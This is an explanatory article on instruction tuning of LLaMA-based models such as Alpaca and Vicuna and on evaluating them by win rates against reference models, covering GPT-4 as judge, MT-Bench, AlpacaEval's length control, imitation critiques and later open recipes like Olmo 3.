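# Instruction tuning and win-rate evaluation against reference models: Vicuna, AlpacaFarm and their successors

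## What instruction tuning and win rates are

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on instructions paired with good answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of continuing its text. A win rate is a way to measure the result. Two models answer the same set of instructions, a judge picks the better answer to each, and the win rate is the share of instructions on which the judge picks the answer from the model under test. The cheap, public version of this practice dates from March 2023, when researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca and a team from several universities released Vicuna. Both teams started from LLaMA, a model that Meta had trained only to predict text, tuned it, and compared the tuned model's answers with those of commercial models. The Alpaca team judged the answers themselves, while the Vicuna team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest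 language model.

### From base model to instruction follower

A base model is a language model that has had no training beyond predicting text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); the software picks a token, appends it and repeats. The model treats an instruction as the opening of a document, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the trouble users had with GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, to the difference between predicting the next word of internet text and doing what a user wants. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model produced more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of the theory of gravity, the theory of relativity, the big bang and evolution.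 This is a reasonable guess at how a web page would continue, since such exercises tend to come in lists, but it doesn't answer the request.

A careful prompt can get around some of this. If the user first writes out a few requests with their answers (a few-shot prompt), the most likely continuation of the next request is also an answer. In instruction tuning, developers train this pattern into the model by continuing next-token training on thousands of texts in which a good answer follows an instruction. Researchers also call this supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned GPT-3 on human preferences as well as written answers. Their labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt narrowed the gap, but the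 labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

This kind of tuning adds little knowledge. OpenAI's procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, and OpenAI describes it as "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. A modest number of examples can improve a model substantially. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers compare the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that follows instructions. The base model won 7% of the comparisons. After tuning on 10,000 examples it won 44%, and a version tuned on 52,000 examples did no better, at 41%.

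### Learning from comparisons

Written answers are one kind of training data. Verdicts are another, and they do not require anyone to write a good answer. Dubois and colleagues call the method learning from pairwise feedback, and it starts from a model that has already gone through instruction tuning:

1. The model produces two answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$, to an instruction $x$. Generation involves random sampling, so the two usually differ.
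2. An annotator reads both and marks the better one, which gives a label $z$ of 0 or 1.
3. Developers collect thousands of such labels and train the model to produce answers of the sort that win.

Dubois and colleagues assume that the labels reflect a reward function $R(x, y)$ that nobody can observe directly. Each label is a possibly noisy indication that $R(x, y_z) > R(x, y_{1-z})$, and the goal of training is to raise $R$ using only these labels. Some methods first fit a reward model to the labels so that it can score any answer, then tune the language model toward high scores. Others tune the language model on the labels directly.

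InstructGPT was trained with a reward model. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for one dataset of some 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for another of 33,000. Ouyang and colleagues state that this training captures the preferences of their labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than any broader notion of human values. A win rate has the same limitation, because evaluation repeats steps 1 and 2 with answers from two different models.

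### Why an answer key falls short

Many tests of language models resemble school exams. MMLU, a standard one, tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions that a short program can mark. Few real requests take this form. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort customers' prompts to early InstructGPT models. Of these, 46% asked for a piece of writing such as a story, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text together made up 8%. AlpacaFarm's test instructions include a question about what would have happened if Turing had not cracked the Enigma code, and a request to turn Martin Luther King's most famous speech into a rap song.

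An older way to score answers to open questions is to have a program count how many words and phrases an answer shares with one that a person wrote. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, work this way. But two good essays on Turing can share hardly any phrases, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, dismiss both methods for open questions. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, note that it is hard to collect reference answers varied enough to cover every good answer, a problem that also affects newer similarity measures.

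In 2023, exam scores were a poor guide to a model's usefulness. Zheng and colleagues used MMLU and MT-Bench to test LLaMA and models tuned from it. MT-Bench is their own set of 80 open-ended questions, each with one follow-up, and GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10.

| Model | Tokens of tuning data | MMLU (% correct) | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
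| Vicuna-13B | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that MMLU and MT-Bench respond to different things. At 13 billion parameters, Alpaca's tuning raised the MMLU score by one point and the MT-Bench grade by nearly two. The paper concludes that benchmarks like MMLU "cannot effectively tell the difference" between tuned models and base models, but training LLaMA-7B on the full set of Vicuna conversations raised its MMLU score by 12 points. Training on about 3,000 selected conversations raised the MMLU score by two points and brought the MT-Bench grade close to its final level. The full set added ten more points on MMLU and almost nothing on MT-Bench.

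Preference and test scores can move in opposite directions. Ouyang and colleagues found that the training that made labellers prefer InstructGPT's answers also lowered its scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and reduced it considerably by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training.

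An MT-Bench grade arguably measures style as well as substance. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches "a style preferred by GPT-4 (or approximately human)". A higher grade is therefore evidence that readers would like the answers more, but it doesn't settle whether they are more accurate. Still, a model that responds to a question with more questions fails its user however much knowledge it contains, and a multiple-choice test can't detect that failure. Zheng and colleagues recommend running both kinds of test.

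### From one verdict to a win rate

Zheng and colleagues print one comparison of LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B in full. The first question, taken from MMLU, is what happens if the Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. Both models correctly reply that the money supply will increase. The follow-up question asks for three examples of how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B lists an increase in the money supply three times in slightly different words, while Vicuna-13B writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, prompted to decide which assistant answered better, describes LLaMA-13B's answer as repetitive and lacking clear examples, and Vicuna-13B's as more helpful, relevant and detailed.

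This is a pairwise comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. A judge can be a person or a prompted language model, which is called an automatic judge. The verdict here looks right, but GPT-4's reasoning wrongly calls Vicuna's answer accurate. Vicuna had written that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, and the textbook effect is to lower them.

To calculate win rates, evaluators compare each model's answers with those of the same reference model, also called the baseline or anchor. Suppose the reference model is LLaMA-13B and the bond question is one of 805 instructions, the number in AlpacaFarm's test set. Vicuna's win on that question counts as 1, and a loss would count as 0. The win rate is the average of all 805 scores, expressed as a percentage, so this one win adds about an eighth of a percentage point.

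AlpacaEval, a stand-alone tool that grew out of AlpacaFarm, automates this procedure. According to PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, the program puts the two answers in random order, has GPT-4 rank them, and averages the resulting preferences over all instructions. If the answers are identical, each side gets half a point. The first version used text-davinci-003 as the reference model, so that model scores 50% on the leaderboard. Vicuna-13B scored 70.4%, or about 567 of the 805 instructions.

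A win rate means little without the name of the reference model. The same Alpaca-7B model scored 26.5% on the original AlpacaEval leaderboard and 2.6% on its successor, AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference and the judge.

### Agreement and rank correlation

Researchers check an automatic judge against people at two levels. The first is agreement on single verdicts, the share of comparisons on which two judges pick the same answer. Judges who choose at random agree half the time, or a third if ties are allowed, so 65% agreement can be weak or respectable depending on the set-up. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are language models prompted to stand in for human labellers, matched the majority of three human votes 65% of the time. Another human matched it 66% of the time.

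Rank correlation is about whole leaderboards. Spearman's version takes each model's rank under two judges, squares the difference $d$ between the ranks, and computes

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

for $n$ models. Identical orderings give 1 and reversed orderings give -1. Dubois and colleagues report win rates for ten systems twice, once with people in the human role and once with simulated annotators. The two orderings differ in two places. People put a LLaMA model tuned by reinforcement learning just above ChatGPT, and the model tuned on 10,000 examples just above the one tuned on 52,000; the simulation has both pairs the other way round. Four systems are off by one rank each, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and $\rho = 1 - 24/990$, or 0.98, which is the figure in the paper.

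A judge can therefore differ from the human majority on a third of single verdicts and still rank the models in almost the right order, as long as its errors do not favour particular models and so average out. If they do, the ranking can be wrong even when agreement is decent. AlpacaEval includes results for a mock judge that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the human majority on 62% of comparisons, against 66% for an individual person, but its rank correlation with the human leaderboard was only 0.27. That correlation is rough because it covers only nine models, but it is too low for the small sample alone to explain.

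### From Alpaca to length control

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), released on 13 March 2023, tested whether an academic budget could produce a model close to text-davinci-003, since university researchers had no comparable open model to study. In a blind comparison by five student authors, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), released on 30 March, tested whether GPT-4 could do the grading instead, and the team called its first attempt "fun and non-scientific". In May, AlpacaFarm tested whether researchers could develop training methods on cheap simulated feedback and find that the same methods performed best with human feedback. AlpacaEval, whose code repository dates from 25 May according to the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, gave developers a quick estimate of how people would rate a model they were still working on. Chatbot Arena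 also opened in May, as a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In June, Zheng and colleagues used those votes, together with expert votes on MT-Bench, to measure how closely automatic judges match human preferences. By April 2024, AlpacaEval had become a public leaderboard on which developers could gain places by making answers longer, so Dubois and colleagues estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. This length-controlled win rate raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

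The AlpacaEval leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page, so it omits the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The test can still be run with EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, which uses GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the reference and, by default, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

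## The shared fine-tuning recipe: Alpaca and Vicuna

Alpaca and Vicuna both start from LLaMA's weights and continue next-token training on a file of demonstrations, which are instructions or conversations with answers for the model to imitate. Meta had already done most of the computation. LMSYS lists 82,000 GPU-hours of training for LLaMA-7B, while the Alpaca run on the same model took three hours on eight A100 processors, or 24 GPU-hours. Since both teams could start from the same weights and use a fairly standard training script, their main choice was where to get the demonstrations.

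### Demonstrations from a model and from users

The Stanford team had a model write them. They adapted a method that Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had applied to the base version of GPT-3:

1. Start a pool with 175 tasks written by people, each with an instruction and one worked example.
2. Draw eight instructions from the pool, usually six by people and two by the model, and have the model continue the list.
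3. For each new instruction, have the model write an input (if the task needs one) and an output. For classification tasks, have it choose the label first and then write an input to fit. Otherwise most inputs get the same label: for a task about spotting grammar errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences.
4. Add the instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every instruction already there is below 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a version of the ROUGE score.

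The second step relies on the tendency of base models to continue a request with more requests. This tendency makes GPT-3 a poor assistant but a decent source of instructions.

It was a less reliable source of answers. The procedure produced 52,445 instructions, and when one author checked 200 examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task but only 58% of the outputs were acceptable. Even so, tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its ROUGE-L score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model. Before tuning, GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and continued past where an answer should end. Much of the gain therefore probably came from learning the form of an answer, which a model can learn even from wrong answers.

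Taori and colleagues kept the 175 seed tasks, simplified the procedure and replaced base GPT-3 with text-davinci-003. Their 52,000 demonstrations cost less than $500 in OpenAI fees. The team restricted Alpaca to academic research because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models and LLaMA's licence excluded commercial use.

The Vicuna team took its demonstrations from ShareGPT, a website where users posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The team downloaded about 70,000 of these, converted the web pages to markdown text, removed inappropriate or poor samples, and cut long conversations into pieces that fit the model's context window (the number of tokens it can process at once). Unlike Alpaca's data, the requests come from real users and the conversations often run over several turns. The answers are also much longer than Alpaca's. In an enlarged version of the data with 125,000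 conversations, Zheng and colleagues report an average of 373 tokens per answer, compared with 65 for Alpaca. LMSYS published Vicuna's code and weights but kept the conversations private, so other researchers had to work with a reconstruction.

### Which tokens count

The script turns each demonstration into one sequence of tokens, with a marker at the start of every turn to show who is speaking and another marker at the end of every answer. The model then predicts each token from those before it, as in its original training, but only some of the predictions count. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, a comparison of twelve instruction data sets, use a loss that amounts to

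$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to it given all earlier tokens. In this technique, called loss masking, the mask $m_j$ is 1 if the token belongs to an assistant's turn and 0 if it belongs to a user's.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Tanzania and the demonstration answers "Dodoma", which for simplicity is a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds $-\ln 0.1 = 2.3$ to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.8, the token adds 0.22. The question's tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict what users will ask, but they are part of $t_{<j}$ and so affect the prediction of the answer. The marker at the end of the answer does add to the loss, which is how the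 model learns to stop. In a longer conversation, every assistant turn adds to the loss, and the model predicts each one from the whole exchange up to that point.

LMSYS lists this masking among Vicuna's changes to Alpaca's script, but Wang, Kordi and colleagues had already masked the prompt by setting its weight in the loss to zero. Vicuna's script applied the idea to multi-turn conversations between user and assistant.

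The formula does not measure whether a demonstration is correct, so if the demonstration had contained "Dar es Salaam", training would have raised the probability of that answer in the same way. Alpaca wrongly names Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, as the capital, but it is unclear whether a bad demonstration or a gap in LLaMA's knowledge caused the error.

### Longer sequences at a lower price

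Alpaca's script allowed 512 tokens per sequence. This is plenty for a 65-token answer but too short for many ShareGPT conversations, so the Vicuna team raised the limit to 2,048. Longer sequences need much more memory. A simple implementation of attention, the operation by which a model relates tokens to one another, stores a score for every pair of tokens, so a sequence four times as long needs sixteen times as many scores. To save memory, the team used FlashAttention, which computes the scores in blocks and never stores the full table. They also used gradient checkpointing, which discards many intermediate results and recomputes them later in the training step, though this slows training.

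More data and longer sequences also raised the training cost, to around $500 for the 7B model and $1,000 for the 13B model. To reduce it, the team rented spot machines, spare cloud capacity that providers sell cheaply but can take back at any time, and used a tool called SkyPilot to restart interrupted jobs and move them to wherever machines were available. This brought the cost down to about $140 and $300. Alpaca-7B's training run cost less than $100, but the Stanford team also had to pay for its data, while ShareGPT's users had produced Vicuna's for free.

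### What a shared recipe buys

Taori and colleagues said they released their data and code partly to allow controlled comparisons. If two models share the same base model, training code and budget, any difference in their scores must come from the data or from chance. Otherwise, a better score could just as well come from a stronger base model or a longer training run.

Alpaca and Vicuna don't make a very clean comparison. The smallest of Zheng and colleagues' Vicuna-7B runs used about as many tokens as Alpaca-7B, yet GPT-4 graded the resulting model 1.4 points higher on MT-Bench. The amount of text can't explain that gap, but the two data sets also differ in the model that wrote the answers, the length of those answers and the number of turns, and any of these could explain it.

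Wang, Ivison and colleagues made a tighter comparison by tuning LLaMA-13B separately on Alpaca's data and on GPT4-Alpaca, which has the same 52,002 instructions but answers from GPT-4 instead of text-davinci-003. On AlpacaEval, the win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 21.9% with Alpaca's data to 63.1% with GPT4-Alpaca, while the MMLU score rose only from 45.0 to 46.9. Since the instructions were the same, the 41-point gain must come from the answers, but it is less clear which of their qualities produced it. GPT-4's answers are about two and a half times as long as text-davinci-003's, and GPT-4 is also the judge. Across all the 13B models in the study, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers.

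### Three amounts of Vicuna data

Zheng and colleagues also varied Vicuna's training data. They tuned LLaMA-7B on the full enlarged set, on only the first turn of each conversation, and on a small selection. For the selection, they took GPT-4-generated conversations of at least three turns, grouped them into 3,000 clusters by similarity, and kept the most central conversation from each.

| Training set | Sequences | Tokens | Passes through the data | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (% correct) |
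|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected conversations | 3,000 | 4.8 million | 5 | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| First turns only | 257,000 | 184 million | 3 | 6.04 | 44.1 |
| All turns | 257,000 | 370 million | 3 | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the selected conversations produced 98% of the full set's MT-Bench gain over the untuned model, but only 18% of its 12-point gain on MMLU. With 128 sequences per update, the small run took about 120 updates and the full run about 6,000. LLaMA-7B therefore learned most of whatever GPT-4 grades highly in these answers within about 120 updates.

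But the small set had advantages. GPT-4 both wrote its conversations and graded the results, so a model that closely imitates GPT-4 may get a better grade than its answers deserve. The other two sets also contain answers from weaker versions of ChatGPT. Training on 3,000 varied conversations written by GPT-4 was enough for a grade near 6, but a random 3,000 might do worse.

The two larger runs are easier to compare because they have the same number of sequences and passes. Adding the later turns doubled the tokens and raised MMLU by three points, but the MT-Bench grade fell by 0.04, which is too little to mean anything. The lack of improvement on MT-Bench is surprising, since half of its grades are for answers to a follow-up question, and the model trained on first turns had seen no follow-ups during tuning. LLaMA presumably learned how conversations continue from its original training text.

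The claim that a model can learn style from little data is better supported than the claim that it needs a lot of data to gain knowledge. The full Vicuna set is less than 0.05% of the size of the trillion tokens on which Meta trained LLaMA-7B, and so little chat text seems unlikely to have contained enough new facts to add 12 points across MMLU's 57 subjects. Tuning may instead have made the model better at applying what it already knew to exam questions. Results from Wang, Ivison and colleagues also suggest this. Of their twelve data sets, Flan V2 raised LLaMA-13B's MMLU score the most, from 42.3 to 50.6. It consists of older language-processing tasks with short answers, which resemble an exam far more than a chat. The model tuned on it won 3.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, the lowest win rate of all.

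### The case against imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the gap between style and knowledge to criticize the whole approach of tuning a model on the answers of a stronger, closed one, which they call imitation. They tuned GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from ShareGPT, public Discord servers and a research corpus. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which.

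The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model continued to help. The models compared much less favorably with ChatGPT on tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about topics in Wikipedia, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models did not improve on MMLU or a programming test either.

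Gudibande and colleagues explain the contrast by showing how closely the tuned models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and a model tuned on 150 million tokens did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 classed as authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example about two reinforcement learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so replacing people with an automatic judge would not have exposed the problem.

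Gudibande and colleagues also tested narrow imitation by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions. This raised the model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, more than half of the way to ChatGPT's. They conclude that imitation can transfer a specific skill, but that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take an enormous and far more varied data set. They recommend that open-source developers put their effort into better base models.

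Some of the gain on Natural Questions may come from answering in the expected form, because the test counts only exact matches and the prompt for the 6,000 synthetic examples asked for answers of a few words. Some of the loss after training on conversations may likewise come from answers that were marked wrong because they gave the right name inside a longer sentence. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between conversational training data and the tests. If they are right, the drop is weaker evidence that tuning made the model less knowledgeable.

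The lack of any MMLU gain is harder to reconcile with other work. Zheng and colleagues measured a gain of 12 points for LLaMA-7B from ShareGPT conversations, and Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured 7 points for LLaMA-13B. The data was similar, but Gudibande and colleagues trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.002, while Zheng and colleagues trained for three passes at 0.00002. A rate a hundred times higher could damage what a model has already learned, although the two rates are not directly comparable because Gudibande and colleagues also rescaled each update by the size of the weight. Their data also included the research corpus and the Discord conversations. Identifying the cause would require changing these factors one at a time.

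### What the broader comparison found

In response to the imitation paper, Wang, Ivison and colleagues agree that imitation had not brought open models level with ChatGPT, but argue that it can improve abilities as well as style if the data is varied enough. As evidence, they show how LLaMA-13B's results vary with the data it is fine-tuned on. The table shows some of these results for grade-school maths problems (GSM), programming tasks (Codex-Eval) and questions in several languages (TyDiQA).

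| Tuning data for LLaMA-13B | MMLU | GSM | Codex-Eval | TyDiQA | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | 43.2 | not tested |
| Worked reasoning examples | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 47.8 | 6.0% |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 | 15.8% |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 30.5 | 70.5% |
| Mixture of seven sets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 45.6 | 56.5% |

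The ShareGPT row is the best evidence for their reply. Training on these conversations, which are broad imitation data of the kind that Gudibande and colleagues criticise, nearly doubled the maths score and improved programming. It also lowered the TyDiQA score by 13 points, probably because almost all of the data is in English. The mixture, which combines four sets of human-written data with three that contain answers from OpenAI's models, avoids that loss and has the best average. Its win rate is 14 points lower than ShareGPT's alone, so a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have chosen the less capable model.

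Both papers find that training data improves the skills it covers and that the base model matters a great deal. When Wang, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned four base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture, the average score ranged from 22.2 for OPT, an older Meta model, to 45.7 for LLaMA-2. Even their 65-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7, against 72.3 for ChatGPT. The papers disagree about how much a broad set of conversations covers, and the gains in maths and programming support Wang, Ivison and colleagues on that question.

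But their human evaluation supports the warning about style. On AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 as the judge, a 7B model tuned on the full mixture had a win rate of 48.6%, against 43.4% for a 65B model tuned only on the human-written part. Eighteen researchers and students also judged answers to 332 instructions. When they rated each answer on its own, they found that the 65B model more often met the request without significant errors or repetition, even though GPT-4 had given the 7B model the higher win rate.

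Imitation also tends to limit a model to what its teacher can do, and it leaves developers subject to the terms of the company that owns the teacher. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) avoided using a teacher. They tuned LLaMA on a small set of examples, then had it write instructions that passages of human-written web text would answer. The model selected the best pairs, and they tuned it further on those. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the model from the second round beat every other LLaMA model that had not learned from a stronger model's output.

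### The recipe in 2025 and 2026

Recent open models still use the Alpaca and Vicuna recipe, but as the first stage of a longer process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with all data, code and intermediate checkpoints public. The main versions are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, largely on tasks where a program can check the result. The code for these stages, Open Instruct, comes from the repository where Wang, Ivison and colleagues published their models in 2023.

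Other groups have kept fine-tuning as the first step. *Represented but misread* (2026), which tracks how models change between checkpoints, lists the training stages for several open model families. OLMo 2 goes from fine-tuning to DPO to reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5 does reinforcement learning before DPO and adds a final alignment stage.

The demonstrations have grown in number and range. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses part of the Olmo 3 process, reports a fine-tuning set of 2.1 million examples, about 40 times as many as Alpaca's. Some 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, the same kind of data as ShareGPT. Another 7,000 come from OpenAssistant, one of the human-written sets in the 2023 comparison. The set also includes about 228,000 examples of tool use and 186,000 of Python programming, skills that Alpaca's data hardly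 covered.

The distinction between base and tuned models has become less sharp. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into the last part of the base model's training, so Olmo 3 has seen many demonstrations before fine-tuning starts. They also release RL-Zero, a variant that skips fine-tuning and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can use it to study how the base model's training data affects the outcome, and it shows that supervised demonstrations are no longer a required first step.

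Training now costs far more. Ettinger and colleagues estimate $2.75 million for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on 56 days with 1,024 processors. About nine of those days went to the stages after base training, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. AlpacaEval is now one of 16 tests in their main results, most of which cover maths, reasoning, programming and knowledge. A model can still have a higher win rate than another and be much worse at maths. Qwen 2.5 32B, an earlier model from Alibaba, has a length-controlled win rate of 81.9%, compared with 69.1% for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, but it solves 13.4% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, while Olmo solves 78.1%.

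The open release allows the kind of controlled experiment that Taori and colleagues had in mind. *Alignment Pretraining*, for example, examines how text about AI in a model's early training affects the model's later behaviour. It reuses Olmo 3's fine-tuning and DPO stages but omits reinforcement learning.

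## How Vicuna was scored: GPT-4 grades, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

LMSYS announced Vicuna in March 2023 as a chatbot with "90%* ChatGPT Quality", with a footnote describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 graded both models' answers to 80 questions, and the figure is Vicuna's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT's, though it is easily mistaken for a win rate. Within three months, LMSYS replaced this test with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena.

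### Eighty questions, two grades each

The Alpaca team had taken its test questions from the Self-Instruct project. LMSYS considered these too easy, because the best chatbots answered them so well that people struggled to tell the answers apart. The Vicuna team built a new test with GPT-4's help:

1. They chose eight categories, including roleplay, coding and maths tasks, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up).
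2. They adjusted their prompt until GPT-4 wrote varied questions that weaker models found difficult, and kept ten per category.
3. They collected answers from LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B, ChatGPT and Google's Bard.
4. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and one other model's answer into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to grade both out of 10, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail.
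5. They added up each model's 80 grades, so the highest possible total was 800.

| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513.0 | 694.0 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583.0 | 704.0 | 121% |
| Bard | 664.0 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693.0 | 638.0 | 92% |

### What the 92% measures

The "90%" in the announcement is the last figure in the table, 638/693, rounded down. The same grades give Vicuna a win rate much lower than 90%. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as better than or equal to ChatGPT's on 36 of the 80 questions (45%) and rated ChatGPT's as better on the other 44. If a tie counts as half a win, Vicuna's win rate was between 22.5% (if all 36 were ties) and 45% (if none were).

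The ratio is so much higher because GPT-4 gave few low grades. Even LLaMA-13B, an untuned base model, averaged 6.4 out of 10 when GPT-4 graded it beside Vicuna. Dividing the scores as the team did gives LLaMA 74% of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. Such a ratio is also meaningful only if zero means no quality, and zero has no such meaning on GPT-4's scale. If a useless answer typically got a 6, ChatGPT's average of 8.7 would be 2.7 points above useless and Vicuna's 8.0 would be 2.0 points above it, making Vicuna 74% as good instead of 92%.

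Vicuna's own total also changed depending on which model it was compared with. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's answers 638 points when it graded them beside ChatGPT's and 704 beside Alpaca's. These were presumably the same 80 answers, since the team describes collecting one set. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Random variation in single grades would mostly cancel out over 80 questions, so GPT-4 probably marked Vicuna down when the other answer was better.

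Within one row of the table, side-by-side grades therefore show which model GPT-4 preferred and roughly how strongly. They mean very little across rows. Vicuna scored 694 against LLaMA and ChatGPT scored 693 against Vicuna, but this doesn't show that Vicuna and ChatGPT are equally good. Grading both answers also makes GPT-4 less consistent. Zheng and colleagues later gave it pairs of very similar answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same 51% of the time when it graded both answers, compared with 65% when it only picked the better one.

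LMSYS warned that the method was not yet rigorous, that language models are prone to making things up, and that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks". The last caveat matters because Vicuna was also weak at maths, and a judge that overlooks wrong calculations will overrate a model that makes them. Vicuna's quality relative to ChatGPT also varied too much by subject for a single percentage to describe it. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that Vicuna-13B's average win rate against other models was 47.5% on humanities questions, compared with 53.8% for GPT-3.5, but only 18.0% on maths questions, compared with 63.8% for GPT-3.5.

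The team has since archived the code for the 80-question test. In a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the team advises against using the test because the questions are "relatively easy" and the procedure does not address position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears.

### MT-Bench's two-turn questions

People wrote the questions for MT-Bench. According to a June 2023 post on the website of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the team studied two months of visitors' prompts and identified eight main types: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, maths, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. The team wrote ten two-turn questions for each type.

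Many MT-Bench follow-ups test whether a model can work with its own earlier answer. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A maths question defines $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, which is 0. The follow-up asks for an $x$ such that $f(x) = 0$. A model that got the first part right can answer $x = 2$ without having to solve a cubic equation. Open models such as Vicuna-7B scored considerably lower on the second turn than on the first, while the strong proprietary models scored about the same on both.

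Follow-up questions are also harder to judge. Zheng and colleagues first split the two turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 mixed up the two assistants' earlier answers. In one case, the user asked for five ideas for turning famous artworks into children's activities, then for a concrete plan for the second idea. One assistant correctly planned an activity around its own second idea, a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down for not using the *Mona Lisa*, which was the other assistant's second idea. Such mistakes became much rarer when the team put both full conversations into one prompt and instructed GPT-4 to focus on the second question.

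### Three ways to use the judge

Zheng and colleagues describe three formats for an automatic judge. In one, pairwise comparison, the judge writes a short explanation before it picks a winner or declares a tie. The prompt also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Because GPT-4 did not reliably follow these instructions, the team ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

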